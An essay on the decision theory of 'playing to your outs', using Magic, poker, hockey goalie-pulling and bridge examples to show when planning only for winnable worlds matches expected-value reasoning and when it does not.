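# Playing to Your Outs: The Decision Theory of Planning for the Worlds Where You Can Still Win

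## Outs in poker and Magic, and what playing to them means

Playing to your outs is advice for a player who is losing a card game. An out is an unseen card that would let that player win. The advice is to work out which cards are outs, then play as though one will come, even when it probably won't. The word "out" comes from poker, and the phrase is common in the trading card game Magic: The Gathering. In 2022, people who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence began using the phrase too. Whether the advice is sound is a question for decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain.

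### The Honolulu semifinal

The best-known example comes from Pro Tour Honolulu, a professional Magic tournament held from 3 to 5 March 2006, which drew 410 players according to MTGTop8's *Pro Tour Honolulu 2006*. In Magic, each player brings a deck, usually of sixty cards, draws one card a turn and tries to reduce the opponent's life total from 20 to 0. Creatures can attack turn after turn. A burn spell deals damage once, and the player chooses whether to aim it at a creature or the opponent. The English player Craig Jones played Zoo, a deck that combined creatures that could be played in the first few turns with many burn spells. His semifinal against Olivier Ruel of France went to a fifth and deciding game.

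Ben Snyder tells the story in *Char To The Face* (2012), based on an interview with Jones. Jones was well ahead until Ruel found Umezawa's Jitte, a powerful piece of equipment for creatures, and climbed to 7 life. Jones destroyed the Jitte, but Ruel then removed Jones's creatures. Ruel attacked with two creatures, a Spirit that dealt 1 damage and Hand of Cruelty, which dealt 2, taking Jones from 6 life to 3. Another attack like it would end the game.

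Jones had a burn spell called Char, which deals 4 damage to one target and 2 to the player who casts it. Mike Flores, commentating, thought the right play was to kill the Hand of Cruelty. Jones instead aimed the Char at Ruel, taking him from 7 life to 3. He told Snyder that killing the creature "merely delays Olivier's victory for a turn". He now needed his next draw to be a burn spell. Ruel told him to slam the card on the table, and it was Lightning Helix, which deals 3 damage.

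In the final, Jones agreed to a prize split with the eventual champion, Mark Herberholz. Snyder puts Jones's earnings at $31,000, $16,000 more than he would have earned by losing the semifinal, and players still call the card the $16,000 Lightning Helix. The $31,000 figure depends on the split, since the prize list in MTG Wiki's *2006 Pro Tour Season* gives $20,000 for second place and $15,000 and $14,000 for the losing semifinalists. MTG Wiki's *Craig Jones* gives his Honolulu winnings as $22,000. The discrepancy doesn't affect which play was right, because in every version winning the game earned more than losing it, and losing more slowly earned nothing extra.

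### Counting outs

Poker players have a method for estimating how likely a hope like Jones's is to come true. In Texas hold 'em, each player has two private cards, and all players share five face-up cards. The dealer turns up three of the shared cards together (the flop), then a fourth, then a fifth, and the players bet between these steps. The best five-card hand wins.

Suppose a player holds two spades and the flop brings two more. A fifth spade would make a flush, five cards of one suit, which is usually good enough to win. There are 13 spades in the deck and the player has seen four of them, so nine are left. The player has seen five of the 52 cards altogether, so 47 are left. That makes nine outs among 47 unseen cards, and the chance that the next card is one of them is

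9/47 ≈ 19.1%.

If that card misses, there is one more to come, with nine outs among 46 cards. The easiest way to get the chance over both cards is to work out the chance of missing twice and subtract it from one:

1 − (38/47 × 37/46) ≈ 35.0%.

The calculation needs no correction for spades that other players may hold. The player doesn't know where any of the 47 cards is, so each is equally likely to come next. At the table, people estimate the percentage chance by doubling the outs and adding one for the next card (19%), or by multiplying the outs by four for the next two (36%).

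Outs are harder to count than the flush example suggests, because a player can complete a hand and still lose. Suppose a player holds the ace and ten of diamonds, and the four shared cards so far are the king and seven of diamonds and the five and jack of spades. Nine of the unseen cards would give this player the best hand anyone could have. Up to nine more would win against some opponents and lose to others. For instance, a second ace would beat a pair of sevens but lose to three kings. With 46 cards unseen, the player's chance of winning could be as low as 9/46, about 20%, or as high as 18/46, about 39%, depending on the opponent's two cards.

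A player with no outs is drawing dead, even if many cards would improve their hand. For example, a player waiting on the last card for an ordinary flush can get it and still lose if the opponent already has a full house, which beats a flush. The player usually finds this out only when the hands are turned face up.

The count of Jones's outs begins with the cards that would deal at least 3 damage to Ruel. Lightning Helix deals exactly 3, and Flames of the Blood Hand, another burn spell listed in MTG Wiki's *Standard RGW Aggro Zoo deck*, deals 4. Shock deals only 2. A second Char would have killed both players at once, which is a draw under the rules of Magic. Jones had already lost 3 life to the attack and 2 to the first Char, and was down to 1 by Snyder's totals.

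In *The $16,000 Lightning Helix*, a 2006 report, Jones describes a full set of four Helixes, the most copies the rules allow. He seems to have had three Flames in the main deck and a fourth in the sideboard, the spare cards that a player may swap in between games. But against decks that attack the opponent's hand, he planned to replace the Flames with Guerrilla Tactics, a spell that deals only 2 damage when cast normally. He mentions Hand of Cruelty as a good target for it, so he may well have made the swap against Ruel.

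Snyder also does not record how many burn spells Jones had already drawn. Counting only burn, Jones therefore had between one and eight outs. If about 45 cards were left in the deck, as there would be after an opening hand of seven and eight more draws, the chance of a winning draw was between 2% and 18%.

### Why Jones didn't need the number

Despite that wide range, Jones told Snyder that the play had seemed obvious. *Playing Ahead Playing Behind* (2015), a strategy column from Magic's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, explains why. It defines an out as a card or situation that has to turn up for you to win, and it advises losing players to "play assuming that one of them will come up". The Jones game is its main example, but the reasoning is easier to follow in a second one.

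A Magic player is losing, and only End Hostilities, a card that destroys all the creatures on the table, can turn the game around. The player can carry on as normal, or prepare for the card by keeping one creature in hand and blocking an attacker with another to save some life. Preparing looks foolish unless End Hostilities is coming, but if it doesn't come, the player loses either way. If it does come, the player who carried on as normal has an even board but very little life, and probably still loses. The player who prepared has more life and a spare creature, and probably wins.

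So the player loses nothing by preparing. According to the column, whether the deck has four copies of End Hostilities or one changes how often the player wins, but not which approach is better.

All of this assumes that the player has only one way to come back and win. The column acknowledges that this is rare, and that a player with several ways to win has to ask how likely each one is and how to keep as many open as possible.

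Magic players were using this vocabulary well before 2015. In a 2006 report that borrows freely from poker, Jones writes that giving yourself "one out" is never a good plan. The out here is a tournament rather than a card, the only qualifier Jones had left back home for the next Pro Tour, in Prague.

By November 2010 Matt Elias, in *The Long & Winding Road*, could write of "playing to outs in the face of likely defeat" and expect readers to follow. Elias counts the outs from the last turn of a tournament final, against a creature far too large to fight. Six cards in the deck would have saved the game on their own, and Elias had three draws to find one. With 45 cards left in the deck, to use the same round figure as for Jones, the chance would have been

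1 − (39/45 × 38/44 × 37/43) ≈ 36%,

which fits with Elias's own remark that he was not the favourite.

In another of Elias's games, the out was a mistake by his opponent, or at least a reasonable decision that turned out badly. The opponent had 20 life and was about to kill him. Elias could win only with Tendrils of Agony, a spell that takes 2 life for every spell either player has cast that turn, including itself. He had seven cards in hand, so casting them all would take only 14. But the opponent was holding spells that cancel other spells, and those would count too. Elias needed the opponent to waste three of them on the wrong targets. He led with cards that looked dangerous, the opponent cancelled them, and Tendrils, the tenth spell, took exactly 20.

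The phrase has since become stock advice. MTGGoldfish's *Epic Moments in Professional Magic* credits Jones with "playing to his only outs", where a conservative player would have used Char to control the board. Andy Ferguson puts the instruction in the title of *Don’t Concede Early. Play To Your Outs. Win More Magic*. The advice has also spread to the digital card game Hearthstone, whose *Midgame Week* passes on guidance from the tournament player Jace Garthright. He warns against "safe" plays that only gain one more turn, and tells players in a losing position to ask which of the opponent's hands they can beat and which play wins most often.

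### Worlds

Garthright's two questions come close to a definition, and a few terms will make it exact. A world is one complete way the unknown facts could be. In the Honolulu semifinal, a world is one order for the cards left in Jones's deck and one hand for Ruel. Jones was in one of these worlds but could not tell which. A plan's win probability is the total probability of the worlds in which it wins.

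A world is winnable if at least one of the available plans wins in it, and lost if none does. A world is settled if the result is the same whichever plan the player chooses. Every lost world is settled, and so is any winnable world in which every available plan wins.

Here are three worlds from the semifinal. I assume, as Jones said, that killing the Hand of Cruelty would have delayed defeat by one turn, giving him two draws instead of one, and that Ruel had no answer to a burn spell. A land is a card that provides the resources to play other cards and does no damage.

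| Next two cards | Char at Ruel | Char at Hand of Cruelty | Kind of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, land | win | loss | winnable |
| Helix, Flames | win | win | winnable and settled |
| land, Helix | loss | loss | lost and settled |

The table has no world in which killing the creature wins and aiming at Ruel loses. If burn was Jones's only way to do damage, almost no such world exists. Ruel had 7 life before the Char, and no burn spell Jones could draw deals more than 4, so two cards can deal 7 only if each deals at least 3. If Jones had already aimed the Char at Ruel, leaving him at 3 life, the first of those cards would win the game. The one exception is when that card is another Char, and the game ends in a draw. Otherwise, Jones's play wins in every world where Flores's does, and in others too, so he did not need to know how many Helixes were left.

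The argument depends heavily on Jones's estimate of a single turn. The Wizards of the Coast column says that killing the creature would have delayed defeat for "a few turns", which could allow a third draw. If the next three cards were a land, a Helix and a Flames, Jones's play would lose because the land does nothing, but Flores's play could win.

A third draw was also possible. If Jones had killed the Hand with Char during Ruel's attack, before it did any damage, he would have lost 1 life to the Spirit and 2 to Char. That would have left him on 3 life against only the Spirit, which would have given him three draws if Ruel added nothing to the attack. Jones plainly didn't expect Ruel to go that long without adding to it. Snyder doesn't give Flores's reasons, but a good case for killing the creature would have to rely on worlds like this one, where Ruel adds nothing.

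Playing to your outs means choosing the plan that wins most often across the winnable worlds, however unlikely those worlds are. It doesn't require optimism. Jones only had to work out which play would be better if he drew a Helix, whether or not he expected to draw one.

He could ignore the lost worlds because a game of Magic, draws aside, is either won or lost. Losing by one point of life is no better than losing by ten, and losing next turn is no worse than losing in three turns. A poker hand, by contrast, is won or lost for an amount of money. A player with nine outs to a flush may have to match a bet to see the next card, and about four times in five that card does not complete the flush. A player who folds, giving up the hand, keeps that money. If the flush never comes, both players lose the hand, but the one who matched the bet loses more money, so the choice still matters in that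 world.

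## The case for planning around the worlds you can still win

Playing to your outs means planning only for the worlds where you can still win. A player with a 5% chance of drawing the right card plans for that 5% and ignores the other 95%. A short calculation shows that, under two conditions, this player ends up with the same plan as one who weighs every world correctly.

### The proof

Let p(w) be the probability of world w, and let win(a, w) be 1 if plan a wins in that world and 0 if it loses. The win probability of plan a is the sum over all worlds

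W(a) = Σ p(w) × win(a, w).

Now split the worlds into two groups. S contains the settled worlds. U contains the unsettled ones, where some plans win and others lose.

In S, it makes no difference which plan the player picks, so this part of the sum is the same for every plan. Call it K. It is the total probability of the worlds that the player wins anyway. The rest of the sum is the probability of U multiplied by the plan's chance of winning if the true world is in U:

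W(a) = K + P(U) × P(a wins | U).

A rival plan b has the same K and the same P(U). Subtracting one equation from the other removes K:

W(a) − W(b) = P(U) × (P(a wins | U) − P(b wins | U)).

As long as P(U) is above zero, the two sides have the same sign, so whichever plan is better within U is better overall. Whether P(U) is a half or one in a million changes only how much better that plan is.

Playing to your outs sets aside only the lost worlds and keeps the ones that every plan wins. The ranking of plans stays the same because a lost world adds nothing to any plan's total.

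The proof rests on two premises. One is that the plans lead to equally good results in the worlds the player sets aside. This is true of every lost world if all losses are equally bad, as in Magic. It may not be true in poker, where some losses cost more than others.

The other premise is that the choice of plan does not change how probable each world is. Without it, K and P(U) could differ between a and b, and the subtraction would fail. A shuffled deck satisfies the premise because the order of the cards is already fixed when the player chooses. Opponents can react to the plan, so with them the premise holds only if each world includes how the opponent would respond to each plan, not just what the opponent does.

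### Two lines and a card that beats both

Suppose a Magic player has 40 cards left in the deck and must win with the next one. Before drawing, the player has to commit to one of two lines. Line A wins if the card is one of two particular cards, and line B wins if it is one of six others. With probability q, the opponent holds a card that beats both lines. The opponent has a separate deck, so the opponent's hand doesn't affect what the player draws.

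Line A wins with probability (1 − q) × 2/40, and line B with probability (1 − q) × 6/40.

| q | Line A wins | Line B wins | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Line B is three times as likely to win at every q below 1, so an optimist who puts q at 0.1 and a pessimist who puts it at 0.99 should both choose Line B, without having to agree on q first. At q = 1 the player cannot win, so the choice makes no difference.

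The player can't ignore a card that beats only one of the lines. Suppose the opponent also has a chance r of holding a card that stops line B but not line A, and that r is the same whether or not the opponent has the first card. Line B's chance is now (1 − q) × (1 − r) × 6/40, so line A is better once r is above 2/3. Again q drops out of the comparison, but r does not. "I lose if they have it" is true only of the first card, because line A can still win against the second.

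### The sure-thing principle

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a more general version of this reasoning, the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting for the result.

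Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) also covers the case that matters here, where a person is indifferent between two acts under one of two possibilities. Let f and g be two acts and B an event. Suppose someone "would definitely prefer g to f, knowing that B obtained", and would not prefer f if B were false. Then they should definitely prefer g before finding out whether B obtains, "provided he does not regard B as virtually impossible".

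In the card example, f is line A, g is line B, and the event is that the opponent does not hold the card that beats both. Line B is better if the opponent doesn't hold that card, and both lines lose if the opponent does, so line B is better overall.

The proviso rules out the player who is drawing dead, but not one who is merely very likely to lose. Savage counts an event as virtually impossible only if what would happen in it never affects a person's choices. A one-in-a-thousand chance does not qualify if the person would still take a free bet on it.

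Savage thought the principle too loose to serve as an axiom, since it depends on what a person knows. He replaced it with a postulate about preferences, called P2, which Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, write as

fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

Here fEh is an act that gives the results of f if event E happens and the results of h if it doesn't, and ≽ means "at least as good as". If two acts have the same results outside E, those results don't affect which act is better. In the card example, both lines lose outside E, but line B would still be better if both won there. Baccelli and Hartmann show that, for anyone with a complete and consistent ranking of acts, accepting P2 amounts to accepting the businessman's case-by-case reasoning.

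Savage's example assumes that the choice doesn't change the probabilities, since one property sale won't swing a presidential election, but he did not state this premise. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, explains the gap with an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In this version, the election is for mayor, buying the property would help the Democrat, and the businessman thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city. Buying is a good deal after the election, whoever has won. But buying before it makes the disaster more likely, so he may be right to refuse.

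Jeffrey's remedy was to limit the principle to cases where the event is independent of the act. Pearl considers this too strict, and requires only that choosing one act rather than the other does not cause the event to become more or less likely:

P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)),

where "do" marks an act that someone chooses to perform, as opposed to one that someone merely observes. A correlation is harmless. Perhaps players who take bold lines tend to have better decks. That would make a bold line evidence of a good deck to a spectator, but a player can't improve the deck by choosing the bold line.

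### With two outcomes, less theory is needed

P2 is part of the foundation of expected utility theory, which assigns each result a number, its utility, and recommends the act with the highest average utility. Baccelli and Hartmann note that most rival theories loosen P2 in particular. If playing to your outs depended on P2, it would be only as secure as expected utility theory.

The economist Maurice Allais posed the best-known challenge to P2 in 1953 with two pairs of gambles. They are easiest to compare as bets on a lottery in which the organiser draws one of 100 tickets at random.

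| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B, because 1A guarantees them a million, but prefer 2B to 2A. This combination violates P2. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever gamble a person takes, so under P2 they shouldn't affect the choice. On the remaining tickets, the two choices are identical.

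The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits the combination. It starts from the utility of the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well and r reflects the person's attitude to risk. Suppose r(p) = p², which makes a person cautious, and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The values are:

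- 1A: 1
- 1B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- 2A: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- 2B: 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200

This person chooses 1A and 2B, so settled worlds can affect the decision after all.

But Allais needed three prizes to get this result. When there are only two possible results, a win and a loss, Buchak's formula reduces to

value of plan a = u(loss) + r(W(a)) × (u(win) − u(loss)).

As long as r always rises with p, a higher win probability gives a higher value. With r(p) = p² and q = 0.9, line A gets a weight of 0.000025 and line B a weight of 0.000225. The cautious player values both lines less than an expected utility maximiser would, but still picks line B. Line B is also the better choice under any theory on which a greater chance of the better of two results is preferable. Because the proof compares win probabilities, its conclusion about which plan is best holds under all such theories.

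Savage's book also contains a version of this argument. Suppose someone can win a prize by betting on one of two events. Adding a "consolation prize" if neither happens but some third event does should not change which event they bet on. The worlds a player wins under every plan are like that consolation prize, so they should not change which plan the player chooses.

### Pulling the goalkeeper

In ice hockey, a lot can depend on recognising that a team can only win or lose, whatever the margin. A team that is behind late in a game can replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, which makes it more likely to score but leaves its own net empty. Art Ross, coach of the Boston Bruins, is traditionally credited with the move. He tried it in a 1931 playoff game with his team a goal down and a minute to play, and Boston lost 1–0.

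*Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) calculates when a hockey team should remove its goalkeeper. Using goals from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season, it estimates that each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds when both goalkeepers are on the ice. If one team removes its goalkeeper, its own chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%.

A team that removes its goalkeeper can expect to concede more goals than it scores, but the league gives no points for a loss, whether by one goal or five. With ten seconds left, a team that is one goal down triples its chance of drawing level by removing the goalkeeper, and the extra risk of conceding does it no harm. At the same scoring rates, removing the goalkeeper with a minute left gives the team about a 10% chance of drawing level before it concedes, compared with about 4% if the goalkeeper stays.

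Earlier in the game, conceding does matter, because a team that is two goals down has less chance of recovering than a team that is one down. The worlds in which the opponent scores next are then no longer settled, and the model can't ignore them. It works backwards from the end in ten-second steps, comparing the expected league points from removing the goalkeeper now with those from waiting, and assuming the team makes the best choice at every later step. A win is worth 2 points, and a tie at the end of normal time is worth 1.5 on average, because overtime follows. These are the results for a 60-minute game:

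| Goals behind | Time left when the team should remove the goalkeeper |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6:10 |
| 2 | 13:00 |
| 3 | 23:40 |
| 4 or more | any time |

NHL coaches whose teams were a goal behind usually waited until about one minute was left to remove the goalkeeper, and Asness and Brown wrote that nobody ever saw a team do it with 13 minutes left when two goals behind. They estimated that removing the goalkeeper at the best time earns a team about 0.05 more points a game than never doing it, or roughly four points a season. Two teams that missed the 2015–16 playoffs would have qualified with four more points.

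The exact times depend on the data. An error in an earlier draft had put the one-goal time at 5:40. Earlier studies, some using figures from a higher-scoring era, mostly recommended between one and a half and four minutes, but all favoured pulling the goalie sooner than coaches did. In Asness and Brown's model, the chance of scoring with the extra attacker would have to be 60% lower for one minute to be about right. The times for three and four goals are less reliable, and Asness and Brown admit that these strain their assumptions much more.

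They also argue that the precise value of a tie doesn't affect the timing, as long as a tie is better than a loss, because a team that is behind must draw level before it can win. That is nearly the two-outcome case, but the value of an equaliser still depends on when it comes, since a team that levels with five minutes left can fall behind again.

Asness and Brown suggest that coaches wait so long to protect their reputations. A coach who removes the goalkeeper with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will face harsh criticism, but one who waits until the last minute and loses 2–1 can say that the game was close. The two defeats are equal for the team but not for the coach, who therefore has a reason to care about worlds that the team should set aside.

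### Assuming the cards lie well

Bridge players routinely use the same reasoning. Two partnerships compete for 13 tricks. Each player has 13 cards and plays one to each trick. The side that wins the bidding names a trump suit, or none, and commits to winning a certain number of tricks, called its contract. One member of that side, the declarer, plays both hands, with the partner's cards (the dummy) face up on the table. The declarer can therefore see 26 cards but doesn't know how the other 26 are divided between the opponents.

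Becker (2022) writes in *The Merrimac coup* that when the result is in doubt, the declarer should assume the cards lie in a way that lets the contract succeed, because "to play otherwise would be self-defeating."

The assumption often implies where other cards must be. *Wishful thinking* (Robson, 1996) gives a hand in which South, the declarer, needed ten tricks with spades as trumps. East had opened the bidding with a call showing 12 to 14 points, counting 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. East won the first two tricks with the queen and ace of diamonds, then led the king, which South trumped. South could lose only one more trick and still make the contract.

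South had to worry about two missing cards, the queen of spades and the ace of another suit in which South held the king and queen. South could capture the spade queen by guessing correctly which opponent had it. East's bid had shown strength, so East seemed more likely to have it.

If West had the missing ace, South would lose two tricks in that suit and the contract would fail, wherever the spade queen was. So South assumed that East had the ace. East had already shown the ace, king and queen of diamonds, worth 9 points, and the missing ace brought the total to 13. The spade queen would make it 15, one more than the bid allowed, so West had to have the queen.

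South led a low spade and played the nine from dummy, which could win only if West held the spade queen. The nine won, so South could draw the remaining trumps and lead twice from dummy towards the king and queen, losing only to East's ace. If East had held the spade queen, the contract would have failed anyway, but by two tricks instead of one.

East may well have been more likely than West to hold the queen across all the worlds that fitted the bidding. But West held it in every world where South could still win, so the correct play was to assume that West had it. A player who assumes that an out will come therefore has to work out what else would be true if it did.

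The Spectator's *Bridge* (2025) describes a similar hand, except that the clue is a bid East did not make. The declarer needed East to have the ace of spades. With that ace and the other cards East seemed to hold, the queen of hearts would have made East's hand strong enough to open the bidding, but East had not opened. The declarer therefore assumed West had the queen and made the contract.

Defenders can use the principle too. In Becker's hand, East could see that the contract would succeed if the declarer held the ace of clubs, so East assumed that their partner, West, had it. The remaining danger was dummy's long club suit, which the declarer could reach only with dummy's ace of hearts. East led the king of hearts, giving up a high card to force out that ace. West held back the ace of clubs on the first round, dummy's clubs became useless, and the contract failed by two tricks. If East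 had led a low heart, the declarer would have made ten tricks.

A player can also plan around a pessimistic assumption. Bernard Magee Bridge's *Assumption* (2026), a glossary entry, defines the term as planning on the basis that a key card is "badly or well placed, as the case may be". The proof explains why either can be right. If the contract will succeed however the declarer plays when the card is well placed, the declarer's choices matter only when it is badly placed, so the declarer should plan for that case. A losing player who reasons this way is playing to their outs, while a winning player should look for the few layouts that could still cause a loss.

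### One plan for worlds the player can't tell apart

Robson's declarer needed one layout and had one play that suited it. It is easier to go wrong when different outs need different plans. In the example with 40 cards, take q = 0. Eight cards would win for one line or the other, so the chance that the world is winnable is 8/40, or 20%. But the player's chance of winning is 15% at best, because the player must choose a line before seeing the card. In general,

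Σ p(w) × maxₐ win(a, w) ≥ maxₐ Σ p(w) × win(a, w).

The left side adds up the results of the best plan for each world, which gives the total probability of the winnable worlds. The right side adds up the results of using one plan in every world, which is all a real player can do.

Many bridge programs calculate something like the left side, using a method called Perfect Information Monte Carlo. The program deals the unseen cards at random many times, in ways that fit what it knows. For each possible play and each deal, it works out the result as if all four hands were face up from then on. It chooses the play with the best average result. This is fast, but it assumes that the declarer will see all the cards on the next turn.

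Ian Frank and David Basin, who began publishing on the problem in 1996, call this mistake strategy fusion in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) illustrates it with a spade suit. One hand has the king, jack, ten and seven, and the other has the ace, nine, eight and six. The declarer can capture the missing queen by guessing which opponent has it. With the cards face up, the declarer always knows where the queen is, so the program predicts all four tricks every time. A real declarer with no clues gets them about half the time.

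The program may then assign no extra value to a play that avoids the guess. *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2011) describes a declarer with four choices. The first wins if West has the queen of spades, the second wins if East has exactly three hearts, the third postpones the decision between these two, and the fourth wins in both cases. Solving each layout separately gives the third and fourth choices the same perfect score. But postponing is useful only if the declarer will learn something before having to decide. This is sometimes possible. With the spade suit above, a good player will play other suits first to find out how the spades are likely to lie.

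Ginsberg noticed that experts avoid the mistake through the way they describe their plans. An expert asked to explain a play might say, "I was playing for West to hold the spade queen," which in effect names the set of worlds where the plan wins.

AlphaMu, the program by Cazenave and Ventos, keeps such a record as a list for each plan, with one entry per layout, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose there are three layouts, and the plans found so far have the lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). A new plan with (0, 0, 1) adds nothing, because the plan with (0, 1, 1) also wins in the third layout and wins in the second as well. A new plan with (1, 1, 0) replaces (1, 0, 0) for the same reason. The program keeps every list that no other list beats in this way, then chooses the plan whose list has the highest average. It counts only whether the contract succeeds. Cazenave and Ventos call this "not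 optimal but reasonable", since in the contract they tested, a tenth trick adds 30 points to a score of 400, but falling one trick short of the required nine scores −50.

Human players can make the same comparison. In one of Pavlicek's teaching hands, the declarer has seven certain tricks and needs nine. Many players would lead diamonds at once, and fail if the suit divides badly. Giving up a heart trick first is safe, and the declarer then succeeds if either suit divides well. With the layouts in the order "diamonds good", "only hearts good" and "neither good", the list is (1, 0, 0) for leading diamonds at once and (1, 1, 0) for giving up a heart first. The declarer can see that the second play is better without knowing any percentages.

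Keeping several lists, and not just the one with the best average, prevents a subtler mistake. Suppose the declarer must choose between a play with the list (1, 0, 0) and one with the list (0, 1, 1). If the layouts were equally likely at the start, the second play has twice the average, but the declarer should choose the first. The defenders could have taken another path earlier, on which the declarer wins only in the first layout. AlphaMu assumes that the defenders know where every card is, so in the second and third layouts they would have taken that path and won. The declarer can therefore expect to be at this point only in the first layout. The right play at one point depends on what could have happened elsewhere in the game, a problem Frank and Basin call non-locality.

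*Optimizing αμ* (2021), a later paper on the program, makes the link to settled worlds explicit. It introduces "useless worlds", which the search can mark as losses because doing so is certain not to worsen the result.

Strategy fusion can also make a program give up too soon. In an example from *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024), a player can leave with −0.6 or stay and play a version of rock, paper, scissors. Staying is worth 0 on average, because the opponent can't see the player's choice. A program that solves each case separately lets the opponent pick the winning reply every time, so it values staying at −1 and leaves. The error shrinks if the program waits longer before treating hidden information as visible, and in a finite game a long enough delay removes it.

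The Monte Carlo method's errors matter much more on textbook bridge problems than on ordinary deals. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) reports that the method solved only 66% of a set of textbook problems, while a method designed to avoid these errors solved over 95%. For ordinary deals, Cazenave and Ventos tested 500 that the Monte Carlo method won between 30% and 70% of the time. With 20 sampled layouts, the Monte Carlo method made 60.2% of the contracts. AlphaMu made 63.0% (14 more deals) when it looked two of its own plays ahead and 62.0% (9 more) when it looked three ahead. With 40 layouts, AlphaMu's best gain was four deals.

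Even when looking three plays ahead, AlphaMu chose a different card from the cruder method in only 2% to 3% of decisions on full deals, which helps explain why the cruder method has lasted. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), which applies search to a digital card game, still lists strategy fusion and non-locality as the cruder method's main defects, but notes that it plays strongly in bridge and the German card game skat.

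## The case for weighing every world

AlphaMu counts only whether a bridge contract succeeds, but a declarer who finishes two tricks short loses more points than one who finishes one trick short. The plan with the best chance of success may therefore lose more points than other plans when it fails, and a declarer who plays to their outs ignores that extra loss.

A second view holds that a plan should be judged by its expected value, the average of its results across every world, weighted by probability. On this view, planning around the winnable worlds is only a shortcut to that calculation. It gives the same answer in Magic, where all losses are equal, but it can give the wrong one in bridge and poker.

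### Putting the lost worlds back

Let v(a, w) be the value of the result that plan a produces in world w. The unit can be points, money or anything else the player cares about. The expected value of plan a is

V(a) = Σ p(w) × v(a, w).

To compare a with a rival plan b, split the worlds into winnable and lost ones and subtract:

V(a) − V(b) = P(winnable) × D(winnable) + P(lost) × D(lost).

D(winnable) is how much better *a* does than *b*, on average, in the winnable worlds. D(lost) is the same average for the lost worlds, and it is negative if *a* does worse there.

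The earlier proof about settled worlds covers the case where D(lost) is zero. The second product then vanishes, and P(winnable) affects the size of the difference but not its sign. When D(lost) is not zero, the sign can also depend on P(winnable). Suppose plan a does 10 points better than b in the winnable worlds and 1 point worse in the lost ones. If P(winnable) is 20%, a is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. If it is 5%, a is worse by 0.45 points.

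Savage's sure-thing principle can't decide between these two plans, because each is better somewhere.

### The break-even rule

Many of these choices come down to trying for a win or playing safe. Say that trying has a chance p of working. When it works, the player ends up G better off than by playing safe, and when it fails, C worse off. Trying is the better choice if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

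p > C/(G + C).

If the gain from success is nine times the loss from failure, a plan is worth trying when its chance of success is more than one in ten. So a plan that will probably fail can still be the right choice. But if the loss from failure is large enough relative to the gain, even a 40% chance of success is too low.

Medicine has a version of the same rule, for deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the version that Pauker and Kassirer devised, in which a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above

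1/(1 + B/H).

B is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and H is how much it harms one who doesn't. Multiplying the top and bottom by H gives H/(B + H), which is the rule above with different letters. If the benefit is five times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 16.7%. Doctors have not used the rule widely, though, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones they follow.

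The rule also shows that whether a chance is too small to act on depends on the stakes. Many guidelines on blood clots class a 30% risk of another clot within five years as high and a 3% risk as low. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that it isn't clear how these cut-offs were calculated. Imagine a drug that prevents 80% of repeat clots but causes serious bleeding in 2% of the people who take it. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a clot exceeds 2/0.8 = 2.5%, so even a "low" risk of 3% would justify it. For a patient who considers a bleed three times as bad as a clot, the threshold rises to 7.5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a term for this kind of preference, so two patients with the same medical risks can rightly make different choices.

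### The price of an extra undertrick

The bridge hand from Robson's column fits the rule closely. South's hopeful line was to play as if West held the queen of spades, which would make the contract if East had the missing ace. If West had the ace, the contract was bound to fail. If we assume that East held the queen in that case, the hopeful line would fail by two tricks instead of one.

The alternative was to play East for the queen. This line could never make the contract, because East held the queen only when the ace was in the wrong place. But it always failed by one trick.

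South needs the scores to compare the two lines. The scoring table in PZBS's *Law 77* gives 30 points for each trick beyond the sixth when spades are trumps, so four spades, a contract to take ten tricks, is worth 120. Making the contract also earns a bonus, which is 500 when the declarer's side is vulnerable. The rules assign vulnerability before each deal, and it raises both bonuses and penalties. Both sides were vulnerable on Robson's hand, so making the contract scored 620, failing by one trick scored −100 and failing by two scored −200.

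The gain from the hopeful line is 620 − (−100) = 720, and the cost is 100. South should choose it if the chance that East has the ace is above

100/(720 + 100) ≈ 12.2%.

Robson called the extra lost trick "a small price to pay", and he was almost certainly right. East's bid promised at least 12 points, and the ace, king and queen of diamonds accounted for only nine. The missing ace was an obvious way to make up the rest, so the chance that East had it was surely well above one in eight.

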